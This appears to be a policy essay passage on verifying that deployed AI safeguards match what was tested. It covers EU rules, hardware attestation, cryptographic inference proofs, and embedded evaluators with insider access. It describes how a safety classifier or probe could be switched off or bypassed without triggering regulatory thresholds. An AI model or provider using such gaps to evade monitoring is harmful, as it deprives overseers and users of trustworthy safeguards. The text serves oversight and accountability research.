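The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Providers must also keep information current for companies that build on their models, but neither duty requires them to publish a changelog.

The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, adds detail on documentation, monitoring and the reporting of updates. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories should update their safety report when they have reason to think the report's justification has been materially undermined.

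Abraham and Bucknall criticize such rules for seldom defining "material" or "substantial". The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold for a substantial modification, but it is based on computing power and applies mainly to fine-tuning. Retraining a guard takes very little computing power compared with training a large model, and changing its decision threshold takes none. A company could therefore switch off a safety classifier without coming near the Commission's threshold.

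The change may still be unlawful, because the duty to keep documentation current may apply. But the provider first decides whether a change to its guard matters, and the AI Office can question that decision only if it learns about the change. A component trigger in the Code would close this gap without new legislation, though only for companies that sign the Code.

### Proof of what ran

The remedies so far depend on honest records. Two technical methods could let customers check for themselves which system answered a request.

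With hardware attestation, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner can't alter without being detected. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights loaded into that area and signs it with a key installed when the chip was made. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in an audit report. Cai and colleagues see this as the method with the lower performance overhead of the two, but it works only on suitable hardware, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

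The other method is a cryptographic proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype of this method called FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment to a model, a short code that ties the provider to one exact set of weights. It then sends, with a response, a proof that this model produced the response. The proof is a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short and quick to check and can keep the weights secret. Anthropic lists secret substitution by a routing service and tampering by an attacker among the problems such proofs could solve.

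The obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a design in which each word uses only part of the model.) Proving one response in a hundred would therefore nearly double the service's computation, while proving one in a thousand would add less than 10%. Spot checks work only if the customer picks the responses after they have been generated, because otherwise the provider could use the right model for those responses alone.

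As with Replicate's hashes, neither method covers a guard unless the provider includes the classifier, the threshold and the routing rules in what it attests or proves. A guard that reads only text is usually small, so proving its decisions should take much less computation than proving a large model's answers. Proving a probe's decisions is harder because the probe reads the main model's internal activations, and the proof would have to cover the computation that produced them.

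Even a perfect proof shows only that the system in use is the one that was tested. If the test was poor, that system may still be unsafe.

### Pledges and evaluators inside the companies

After the episode of Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* pointed out that a provider could alter answers for one political party, or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. It proposed two steps that companies could take immediately. They could pledge not to use undisclosed changes that apply only under certain conditions, and they could publish a "system spec" describing how the whole service should behave, whereas current documents describe the model. An employee who found a violation would then have a clear reason to report it. Forethought considers this protection rather weak and expects outside verification to replace it.

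That verification has begun in a limited form. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work with company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

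People in this position could check most of what outsiders can't. They could compare the guard in production with the one in the safety report, read the internal change log, look for channels that bypass the classifier, and ask engineers why a threshold changed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) mentions verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments and identifying its blind spots. An evaluator with access to the logs might have found a blind spot such as a software flag that turned off screening for eleven months.

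Two recent reviews show how much even partial access can change a judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only the internal version of the August Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

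The other case concerns how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded firmer than the evidence behind it.

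Insiders' findings are hard for anyone else to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

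These reviews dealt with misalignment and the pace of research, so they don't yet show that an embedded evaluator can check whether a deployed guard is the one that was tested. Six people can't inspect every patch to a classifier that changes daily, but they could check that the company's version log is complete and retest a few updates chosen at random. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A useful early standard would require every report to give the private version number of each guard examined, so that readers could tell when the findings had gone out of date.
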